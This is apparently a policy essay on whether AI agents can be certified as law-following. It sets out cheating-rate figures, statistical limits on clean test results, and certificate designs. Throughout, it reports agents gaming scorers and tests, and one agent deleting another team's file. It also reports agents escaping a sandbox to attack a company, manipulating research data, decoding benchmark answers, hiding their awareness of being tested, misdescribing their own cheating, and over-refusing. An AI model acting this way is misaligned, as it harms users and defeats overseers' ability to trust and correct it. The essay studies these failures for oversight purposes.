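The most current public figures, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The AI security company launched the tracker in December 2026, and it averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

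*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rest of the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

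A low cheating rate is weak evidence that an agent obeys the law, because an agent can break the law without cheating whoever gave it the task, for example by billing customers, as instructed, for something they never bought. Editing a test so that faulty code passes is cheating, but it usually isn't illegal. The rate is still some evidence, because cheating and lawbreaking can both involve ignoring a limit to reach a goal. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which would probably have been a crime if a person had done it.

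Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, so it has some of the same incentives as a monitor who hopes for more work. It rightly has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

The British government's AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it tested for it. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The rates included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 had a clean record in Li and colleagues' test, so a clean record on one set of tasks doesn't rule out cheating on another.

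Asking an agent what it did is an unreliable check. UK AISI reports that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. In Li and colleagues' test, Grok 4.20 was much better at recognizing its violations, but it had a scoring guide and the full record of the run.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

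Suppose an agent breaks the law on a fraction *p* of its tasks, and each trial in a test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no violation in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The sixty clean payments at the invented manufacturer gave a bound of 3/60, or 5%.

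If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 0.1%. An agent with that rate would break the law about 1,000 times in a million tasks, yet it would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the test alone can't show that. A tester would need three million trials without a violation to lower the bound to one violation in a million tasks.

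Even one failure moves the bound noticeably. With a single violation in 3,000 trials, it rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The formula treats all violations alike, though a thousand late notices to customers might be tolerable and a thousand bribes plainly would not be. It also depends on the trials being independent and resembling the agent's real work, and tests of agents usually fall short on both.

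### Repeated trials and agents that copy each other

Testers often run the same scenario many times, but an agent that behaves well once will probably do so again, so the extra runs add little information. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario. The test then contains only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the violation rate is 3%, or 30,000 violations in a million tasks.

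Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its violation rate would be about 3/80, or 3.75%. But the runs were two versions of 40 scenarios, so Li and colleagues counted by scenario and reported an upper bound of 8.81%. Part of the increase comes from a slightly stricter formula, since 3/40 would be 7.5%.

Lichkovski and colleagues also calculated margins of error with and without assuming that the trials were independent. If they were, the small model Qwen3 8B's true rate of legal behavior would probably lie between 49.5% and 55.9%. When the researchers allowed for similarities between trials, the range was about two and a half times as wide, from 44.5% to 60.8%. The trials therefore provided roughly as much information as one-sixth that number of independent trials would have.

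Agents may also influence each other while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

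A test of one agent at a time might correctly measure a violation rate of 0.1%, while a company running hundreds of agents together could have far more violations than that rate predicts. The violations could also come in a burst, as Knight Capital's faulty orders did, instead of being spread evenly over a million tasks.

### When the test doesn't resemble the job

Most of these tests deliberately exaggerate temptation. In Lee and colleagues' test, every task with a rule forces the agent to choose between the rule and the goal, but a real agent may go days without facing such a choice. If a conflict came up once in every 1,000 tasks, an agent with a violation rate of 43.6% would break a rule 436 times in a million tasks, or in about 0.04% of them. How often conflicts arise in real work matters as much as how the agent responds to them, and none of these tests measures that frequency.

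If an agent commits no violations in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on its violation rate for that kind of work is about 0.1%. If every trial involved a conflict between the law and the agent's task, and such conflicts arise once in 1,000 tasks, the bound for all tasks is about one violation in a million. But if the trials were a random sample of ordinary work, only about three would have involved a conflict. The 0.1% bound would still hold for that mix of work, but the test would show almost nothing about how the agent behaves in a conflict.

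Small changes in the situation can also produce large changes in behavior. Li and colleagues included two scenarios in which the agent had to check whether research data met a statistical threshold. Models preparing a journal article manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs, while models preparing a grant renewal did so in 4.5%. It isn't obvious beforehand which scenario would be worse, so a tester who tried only the grant renewal could have badly underestimated how often models would manipulate data for the journal article.

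Newer versions of a model aren't always better behaved. On the same 40 scenarios, GPT-5.1 had violations in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%. Five of the nine model families improved between versions and four got worse, though most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues say their benchmark can compare models but doesn't support "general safety certification" or estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use.

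### Agents that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. An agent that recognizes a test may follow the rules only during the test, just as an employee may follow them only while an auditor is watching.

Recent models clearly have some ability to recognize when they are being tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Anthropic's March finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. This is an extreme case because the model used its awareness to cheat rather than to look well behaved.

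Models can also guess wrong about what a test measures. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game a test by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI. Forkast reports that in about 70% of the samples where the model did this, it was completely mistaken about what was being measured, so its strategies didn't work. Forkast also concludes that the model has learned not to write down its awareness of being tested. If so, researchers who look for signs of that awareness in its written reasoning will find too few.

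A model that recognizes a test may obey rules it would otherwise break, making the measured violation rate too low. It might also break rules more freely because it has concluded that the money and the customers are imaginary, making the rate too high. The first error is more dangerous for anyone relying on a clean result. None of these findings shows how large either effect is for illegal acts.

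Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. Okamoto and colleagues set theirs in an ordinary workplace chat for this reason. But testers will have to keep improving their scenarios as models get better at spotting artificial details.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train many models by having them attempt tasks and scoring the results with an automated grader. They hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Observers can't tell which it has learned by watching its behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

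Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse.

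Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The model apparently became more responsive to its grader as training went on.

The method is clever because the researchers never mention the grader's preference in the task itself, where a model might recognize it as a trap. When the conflict between grader and user was stated openly, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the user. The results don't describe o3 as OpenAI released it, since the company's safety training might have reduced the effect. Breaking a promise to a supervisor also isn't necessarily illegal.

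A model that tends to do whatever scores well will obey the law in a test if obedience appears to raise its score. Running more trials won't solve this problem, because the model can pass every one for the same reason. The results therefore leave open how the model will behave when nobody is grading its work. A similar question arises for companies, whose improvement under a monitor may fade after the monitor leaves.

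Reading the model's reasoning catches only some of the cases in which it acts to please a grader. On tests designed to reveal this behavior, the two o3 versions acted to please a grader in 39–42% of transcripts but wrote about graders in only 30–32%. Højmark and colleagues suggest that researchers change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behavior changes, rather than trust either the reasoning or the score.

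### What experiments add to company reviews

The clearest advantage of experiments is that they can isolate a cause. When Lee and colleagues moved a rule from an internal document into the user's request and changed nothing else in the task, the violation rate fell from 32.2% to 4.7%. A monitor who finds more skipped checks in Vietnam than in Poland can't repeat the same period in Vietnam with different managers. Monitors have to infer causes from interviews and records, and interviewees may have reasons to mislead them.

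Repetition also makes rare behavior easier to find. Siemens's monitor met fewer than 1% of the company's employees outside manufacturing, while Lee and colleagues completed 13,968 runs. A tester can create a situation that an agent would rarely face in practice, such as a missing signature on the last day of the quarter, and repeat it with the same version of the agent as often as the budget allows.

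Experimenters can't safely give these tests real consequences. Ward (2026) argues in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that nobody may let an AI commit actual crimes to find out how far it would go. Tests therefore use invented patients and simulated payments, which is one reason agents may recognize that they are being tested.

Reports from real use can't show how often AI agents break the law. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, such as deleted files and unauthorized access. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe. The incidents are unverified, and many aren't illegal. The collection doesn't record how many tasks agents completed without complaint, so nobody can calculate a violation rate from it. It also leaves out violations that no user noticed.

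## Whether "reasonably designed" could certify an AI agent

An outsider could judge an AI agent, or the company that built it, by the standard monitors apply to compliance programs. Scholars who want law-following AI have so far suggested other ways to decide which agents pass.

### What the scholars propose

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the fullest proposal. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to act illegally for the people they work for. The agents would have to follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but perhaps not every law.

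O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a government agency could deploy an AI agent only if it first reached "some minimal score" on an evaluation of how well it follows the law. They want this check in advance because penalties after the fact often fail. A sophisticated agent's illegal acts can be hard to detect, a company may be unable to pay for the harm, and immunity rules block many lawsuits against officials. The article doesn't set the score or design the evaluation.

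O'Keefe and colleagues are much less certain about private companies. They think an approval system like the one for new drugs could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. As a milder option, the law could require developers to disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

The article also lists duties that the law could place on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. One version would require developers "to take reasonable care to ensure" that an agent follows the law. This is the closest the article comes to the monitor's standard, but it doesn't call for outside certification.

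Two of the article's more speculative ideas involve certificates. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a digital ID showing a minimum score on tests of obedience to law. Chipmakers could design chips that run only agents certified by a public or private body. The article does not specify what that body would examine.

In August 2025, more than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge, England. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that the policy needs some method for deciding whether an agent is sufficiently law-following, but they offer none. They also report little consensus on the main open questions. The participants discussed "reasonableness" at length, but mostly as a standard for judging an agent's behavior in a particular case.

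The 2026 paper on legal alignment by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues is mainly a research agenda and sets no passing standard.

In a 2025 critique of law-following AI, Hernandez Delgado accepts that the law could give agents duties without making them full legal persons. Hernandez Delgado's main doubt is whether developers can make obedience last. An agent might show "performative compliance," obeying the law under evaluation and breaking it once oversight weakens. Hernandez Delgado suggests testing for this and monitoring agents after deployment.

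None of these four works proposes certifying an agent as "reasonably designed and implemented" to follow the law. The minimal score is an outcome standard. The duty of reasonable care is closer to a process standard, but it applies to the developer.

### What the White House accord asks of auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They set the date with the Trump administration under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement signed in September.

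The accord calls for internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the auditor must assess whether the controls work. The controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.

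Hacking is usually illegal, so the auditors will look at one kind of lawbreaking, but these terms don't require them to examine whether an agent would pay a bribe or evade taxes.

Published accounts of the accord don't mention a statement the auditor must sign or a level of confidence the auditor must reach. According to the White House's December wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety." This could mean a permanent job or a single review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

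"Working" could be a stricter test than "reasonably designed," because sensible controls can still fail. But the companies are due to set their own minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who simply applies those standards could repeat the mistake of Knight Capital's reviewers, who started from the firm's list of existing controls.

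Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such reviews and would benefit from formal requirements, but the criticism is fair. The accord also has no announced penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding."

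### One purchasing agent and three possible certificates

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that buys parts and equipment for 400 manufacturers. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates prices, pays invoices and arranges shipping. In one week at one manufacturer, it runs into three legal problems.

A sales manager at a state-owned steel mill abroad offers a scarce batch of steel at a discount if the buyer also pays $5,000 to a consultancy, invoiced as "market research." The consultancy belongs to the manager's brother and does no work, so the payment is a bribe.

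The agent then orders vacuum pumps from a supplier in Ohio for the manufacturer's plant overseas. Since a rule change three weeks ago, exporting that model to the plant's country has required a government license. The rule is clear, but the agent has to know about it and identify the pump correctly.

Finally, the agent buys a machine and its software for a single price in a state that taxes equipment and exempts software. Two competent tax advisers would divide the price differently, and no court has decided which division is right.

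An outsider could certify three different things about this agent.

A **program certificate** would state that the developer's program for making its agents follow the law is reasonably designed and implemented. The certifier would examine how the developer trains, tests, monitors and corrects its agents. This certificate is the closest equivalent to a monitor's final certification because it concerns an organization and its routines. It could still be correct even if the agent pays the steel mill manager's brother.

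An **agent certificate** would state that one version of the agent is itself reasonably designed to follow the law. The certifier would examine the model, its standing instructions, the tools it can use and the limits on its payments. In the bribe example, the certifier would check whether the agent recognizes common ways of disguising a bribe, and whether the payment system would stop the $5,000 if the agent didn't.

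A **rate certificate** would state that the agent's measured violation rate is below a limit, whatever methods the developer used. The certifier would test the agent on thousands of simulated bribe requests and export orders and count the violations.

| | Bribe request | Export restriction | Unclear tax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program certificate | The developer trains and tests for disguised bribes and studies new ones | The developer adds new restrictions promptly | The developer has a policy on unclear law and takes legal advice |
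| Agent certificate | This version spots common disguises, and unvetted payees get no money | This version checks the item and destination before shipping | This version picks a defensible reading or asks, and records why |
| Rate certificate | The agent pays in fewer than 0.1% of simulated requests | The agent ships illegally in fewer than 0.1% of test orders | There is no agreed answer to score |

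The rate certificate suits the export restriction best, because software can compare each shipment with the official list. It works fairly well for bribes if the simulated requests are as varied and devious as real ones. It hardly works at all for the tax rule. A tester could count how often the agent asks for help, but the law doesn't require asking about every doubtful tax rule, and doing so could make the agent useless.

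A single limit on the violation rate would also allow far more violations of some laws than of others. Suppose each of the 400 manufacturers makes 50,000 purchases a year through the agent, or 20 million in all. If one purchase in 10,000 involves a bribe request, there are 2,000 requests a year, and a violation rate of 0.1% would mean two bribes. If one purchase in 100 needs an export license, the same rate would mean 200 illegal shipments.

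A customer choosing an agent would probably learn most from the agent certificate, since it concerns the product the customer will use. A program certificate is better evidence about the next version. A regulator would want both, with the measured rates as part of the evidence for each.

### Unclear law and honest readings

The tax problem is the best argument for a standard based on reasonableness. Much of the law is unsettled or depends on facts that are hard to establish, and a certifier can't count violations without knowing what a violation is. A certifier can still check whether the agent noticed the uncertainty, consulted the right sources and chose a reading that a competent adviser could defend. Many laws also require people to act reasonably, so a certifier who didn't judge reasonableness would have to leave out large areas of law.

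O'Keefe and colleagues consider how an agent should handle such cases. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, but it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, though some legal questions are unlikely ever to reach a court. It would also need limits on what it may consider when predicting, so that it doesn't treat an act as legal because it expects it could bribe the judge or hide the evidence.

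A reasonableness standard may let an agent always choose the reading that suits its user. O'Keefe and colleagues also note the need to distinguish a good-faith effort to follow the law from a rationalization. A tester could partly address this problem by giving the agent the same tax question twice, once where treating the machine's price as mostly software saves the user money and once where it costs the user money. An agent that reads the law in good faith should divide the price the same way both times. If its reading changes with the user's interest, the certifier has good evidence against the agent without having to decide which reading is correct.

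A careful human adviser might also lean toward the client when the law is unsettled, and tax law often allows that, so the certifier would need to decide how much leaning is acceptable. That question is narrower than what the tax rule means, and a test can measure how much the agent leans.

### Mistakes, refusals and perfect obedience

Supporters of the standard can also argue that perfect obedience is impossible and perhaps undesirable. According to the article, an agent should probably sometimes take an action it predicts may be unlawful, at least for some laws, partly because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues add that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. If agents obeyed every rule automatically, rules that officials rarely enforce could have effects that legislators never intended.

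An agent can also avoid violations by refusing to do its job. For example, the purchasing agent would never pay a bribe if it rejected every foreign supplier. The workshop participants discussed such "overrefusal," along with the risk that an agent might learn to refuse people because of traits such as sex. The purchasing agent might likewise treat a supplier's nationality as a sign of corruption and turn away honest businesses. A certifier who counts only violations would reward some of these failures, but one who asks whether the agent is reasonably designed can consider them.

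But tolerance for mistakes shouldn't extend to knowing violations. A careful employee could misidentify a pump. Paying the $5,000 after working out that the consultancy is a front should count for more than many misread product codes. The distinction matters because in several experiments agents broke rules they had just read.

The certifier would need a way to tell what the agent knew. Many workshop participants were skeptical of attributing mental states to AI systems, but most favored some version of inferring them from what best explains the system's behavior. In the bribe case, the certifier could strengthen the evidence that the consultancy is fake and see whether the agent becomes less likely to pay. If it doesn't, training the agent to spot fronts better probably won't help.

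### What process evidence can reach

A certifier who examines the agent's design can learn how it would act in situations no tester has thought of. The steel mill manager might ask for a donation to a school, a job for his daughter or payment in a currency the tests didn't include. Nobody can simulate every version of the request, but a rule that blocks payments to anyone the manufacturer hasn't vetted would stop many of them. A certifier can check whether the rule exists and whether the agent can get around it.

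The developer's routines matter for the same reason. A test score doesn't show whether the developer would hear about a new kind of disguised bribe that one manufacturer discovers, or how soon it could correct the agent for the other 399 manufacturers.

Process evidence is less informative about the model itself. A company that trains its staff well, pays them sensibly and investigates complaints has some reason to expect better behavior, because people have long experience running organizations and know roughly what helps. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents. The workshop proceedings state that developers don't know how to make systems that reliably act as their users intend. A developer could therefore use the best methods available, document every step and still produce an agent that breaks the law whenever the reward is large enough.

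"Reasonably designed" could therefore mean that the developer did as well as anyone could, or that the result is good enough to use. The difference is usually small for corporate compliance programs, since a company that does what good companies do will probably have an adequate program. It could be large for agents. If the best available agent pays one in ten disguised bribes, its developer may have acted reasonably, but no manufacturer should let the agent approve payments. To be of much use to a buyer, the certificate would have to mean that the agent is good enough to use, which requires evidence from tests as well as from the developer's files.

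### Who decides what is reasonable

Monitors have no published passing standard either, but they can compare a company with many others and with the elements listed in the Sentencing Guidelines. Certifiers of law-following AI agents have no settled practice to use for comparison. Two honest certifiers could disagree about the purchasing agent because one expected a human to approve every foreign payment and the other thought this excessive.

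The workshop proceedings describe research in which language models judged reasonableness much as human jurors did. Asked whether someone was negligent for not taking a precaution, both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness. If certifiers think the same way or use AI models to score agents, they could judge an agent reasonably designed even though it lacks a useful precaution, because few developers in a new industry take it.

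The human comparison may also be too lenient, since an agent can check an export list on every order without getting tired. One proposal discussed at the workshop would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than "the combined incident rate for all actors," human and AI, doing the same kind of work. An advantage of this test is that it becomes stricter as agents improve. However, it requires a known incident rate, and although insurers have good figures for car crashes, nobody knows how often human purchasing staff pay bribes.

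Certifiers could make "reasonable" more predictable by agreeing on written criteria. AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents, already exists, and Desai reports that accountants are starting to offer it together with a common type of audit of companies' controls. Such criteria would at least let buyers see what a certifier looked for, but they could also entrench a weak practice if developers have too much influence over the drafting. The internal standards due in January 2027 carry the same risk.

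### When the agent changes

A developer may replace the model behind the purchasing agent several times a year. Upstart changed its credit model before its monitor had finished studying the old one, and new versions of some AI agents have broken rules more often than earlier versions. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

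The agent can also change without a new model. A manufacturer might rewrite the agent's instructions to put more weight on speed, or connect it to a second bank account. The law can change too. If the rule on pumps changed three weeks ago, a certificate signed a month ago would describe a purchasing agent that followed the old rule.

Staleness is most serious for rate and agent certificates, because both rest on the behavior or design of one version. A program certificate lasts longer, because if the developer tests every new version thoroughly and withholds those that do worse, replacing the model is part of what the certifier approved. Companies change too, but a company rarely replaces its whole workforce overnight, while an agent's developer can do something close to that by replacing the model.

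### When every copy makes the same mistake

All 400 manufacturers use the same agent, so they share its errors. If they used unrelated agents, each with a 1% chance of misreading the new export rule, about four manufacturers would ship pumps illegally. With one shared agent and the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that nobody ships illegally and a 1% chance that all 400 do. The average is four in both cases, so a certificate that gives only an average rate would not show the difference.

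Regulators probably shouldn't certify an AI agent just because it is "reasonably designed", since many copies could make the same mistake at once. Four illegal shipments are a routine enforcement matter, but 400 in the same week could defeat the purpose of the restriction. Legal interpretation could pose a similar problem. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one district judge's ruling might change the behavior of every law-following agent at once, giving that judge's legal philosophy unusual influence.

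Shared errors are easier to correct, because a developer that finds the misreading can fix every copy, whereas a monitor who fixes a problem in Brazil still has to look for it in Vietnam. Testing one copy also provides evidence about the others if the manufacturers use similar instructions and tools. Developers can limit the damage by releasing a new version to a few customers first and by capping how many unusual transactions the agent may complete before a person reviews them. A certifier could reasonably require both.

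### Behavior under observation

Hernandez Delgado's concern about performative compliance applies to all three certificates but affects them differently. A rate certificate depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in actual use, and some models can distinguish the two.

An agent's certification can rest partly on controls that work regardless of what the agent is trying to do. A payment system that rejects unvetted payees will block a payment to the steel mill manager's brother whether or not the agent realizes it is being tested. Such controls don't cover everything, since the agent could still promise the manager a favor by email.

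The certifier can also sample real transactions after deployment. If people review 2,000 randomly chosen purchases a month and the agent can't predict which ones, it can never count on misbehaving unseen. An agent that obeys only because somebody may be looking would then obey most of the time. This benefit, like the effect of a monitor, may last only as long as the reviews do. But continuous review of an agent is much cheaper than keeping a team of lawyers at a company, so there's less reason to stop.

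Reviewing real transactions would reduce the manufacturers' privacy, because the records contain their prices and messages. The manufacturers would have to agree to the review, and some would refuse.

### Who pays the certifier

The developer would probably pay for the certificate, as companies pay their monitors, which would give the certifier the same reason to be lenient. The consultant that softened its report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, for example, was working for the bank. But the government chooses a company's monitor, restricts the monitor's later work for the company and can still prosecute the company. The accord has no announced equivalent to any of these protections.

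Evaluators have proposed some rules themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, or have other significant business with them. The last condition would probably exclude some large consulting firms, which sell many services to the technology industry.

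Anthropic accepts part of this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and it has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's. This could give METR a much better view than Guidehouse had of Meta's advertising system, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite. Huo's report on the wider field, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), finds many open questions about evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

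Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator or industry body could assign the certifiers. That would remove most of a certifier's incentive to please a particular client. But certifiers might then know less about each developer's systems, and few people are qualified yet.

### Repairs

Several changes would make an agent certificate more useful than a copy of the monitor's. They would also make it more expensive.

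The certificate should specify the exact version it covers, including the model, standing instructions, tools and payment limits. For the purchasing agent, it would have to describe a range of permitted settings, because 400 manufacturers won't all use the same ones. The certificate would no longer cover a manufacturer that connects the agent to a bank account outside that range. This rule would take little effort to follow, and without it a customer can't tell whether the product on sale is the one that was certified.

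The certificate should also expire. AIUC-1 certification includes retesting every quarter, which seems a sensible interval for an agent that handles money. An expiry date helps when the law or criminals' methods change but the agent doesn't. It works poorly for new versions, though, because the developer could release one the day after the certificate was signed.

The certifier should therefore test each new version before release. A full review each time would be impractical, but the certifier could rerun the main simulations and save interviews and design reviews for larger changes. Running 3,000 simulated bribe requests, 3,000 export orders and 3,000 pairs of tax questions would take 12,000 runs, fewer than Lee and colleagues completed for one study. The certifier would have to keep the scenarios secret and replace them regularly because they could otherwise leak into training data, a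 risk that the workshop proceedings raise for all such tests.

If a developer can retest without limit, an agent that should fail can eventually pass by chance. An agent with a 0.1% violation rate has about a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no violations in 3,000 trials. If the developer submits a new version with the same violation rate every month, the chance that at least one passes within a year is about 46% (1 − 0.95^12). The certifier should record every attempt and require a longer test after a failure.

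Requiring zero violations would also fail some good agents. An agent with a violation rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would fail about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 26%). Allowing a few violations in a larger number of trials would separate good agents from bad ones more accurately, but the test would cost more to run.

An agent should have to reach minimum test scores before the certifier considers anything else. This would combine the article's minimal score with the monitor's broader judgment. The minimum should be much higher for not knowingly paying bribes than for identifying pumps correctly. There should also be a minimum for completing lawful orders, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everything. For the tax rule, the minimum could be for how consistently the agent reads the law when its user's interest changes. Minimum scores prevent the worst use of "reasonable,"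 which is to excuse bad results with good paperwork. They also give developers a reason to train for the test, so reaching them shouldn't be enough for certification.

Developers and their customers should report violations to the certifier. At 2,000 bribe requests a year, a true violation rate of 0.1% would produce two bribes on average. If seven were reported, the certifier should conclude that the rate was almost certainly higher, because a rate of 0.1% would produce seven or more less than 0.5% of the time. The tests may have been too easy, or the agent may have behaved differently in them. A low count would be weaker evidence, since successful bribes tend to stay hidden. The certifier shouldn't punish a developer just for reporting more violations, or developers will look for them less carefully.

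The certifier should also publish a short report, much as Root Martinez proposes for monitors. It could give the agent's version, the scope, the test results, the failed attempts and the certifier's reservations. Desai asks for much of this, and Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Some details should stay private, including the test scenarios and customers' records, but the result should be public. A public report would also let a manufacturer see that the certifier had tested the agent on bribery and exports but not on, say, competition law.

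These repairs all depend on the certifier being able to refuse certification and on a refusal having consequences. Under the accord, a refusal would go to the company's own board committee, and the company could apparently release the model anyway. Government purchasing is probably the easiest place to start, because an agency can decline to buy an uncertified agent without a new approval system for the whole market. It is also where O'Keefe and colleagues most want a check before deployment.

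Insurers could impose a similar condition on private buyers by charging more to cover uncertified agents. But according to the workshop proceedings, cyber insurance doesn't seem to have done much to improve companies' security. Insurers would need reliable data on agents' violations to set prices, and so far they have little.

The certifier should receive the same fee whether or not it certifies the agent, and the developer shouldn't be able to replace a certifier in the middle of a review. Even then, a regulator should track how often certifiers refuse, since a certificate that nearly every agent gets would be little help in choosing between agents.
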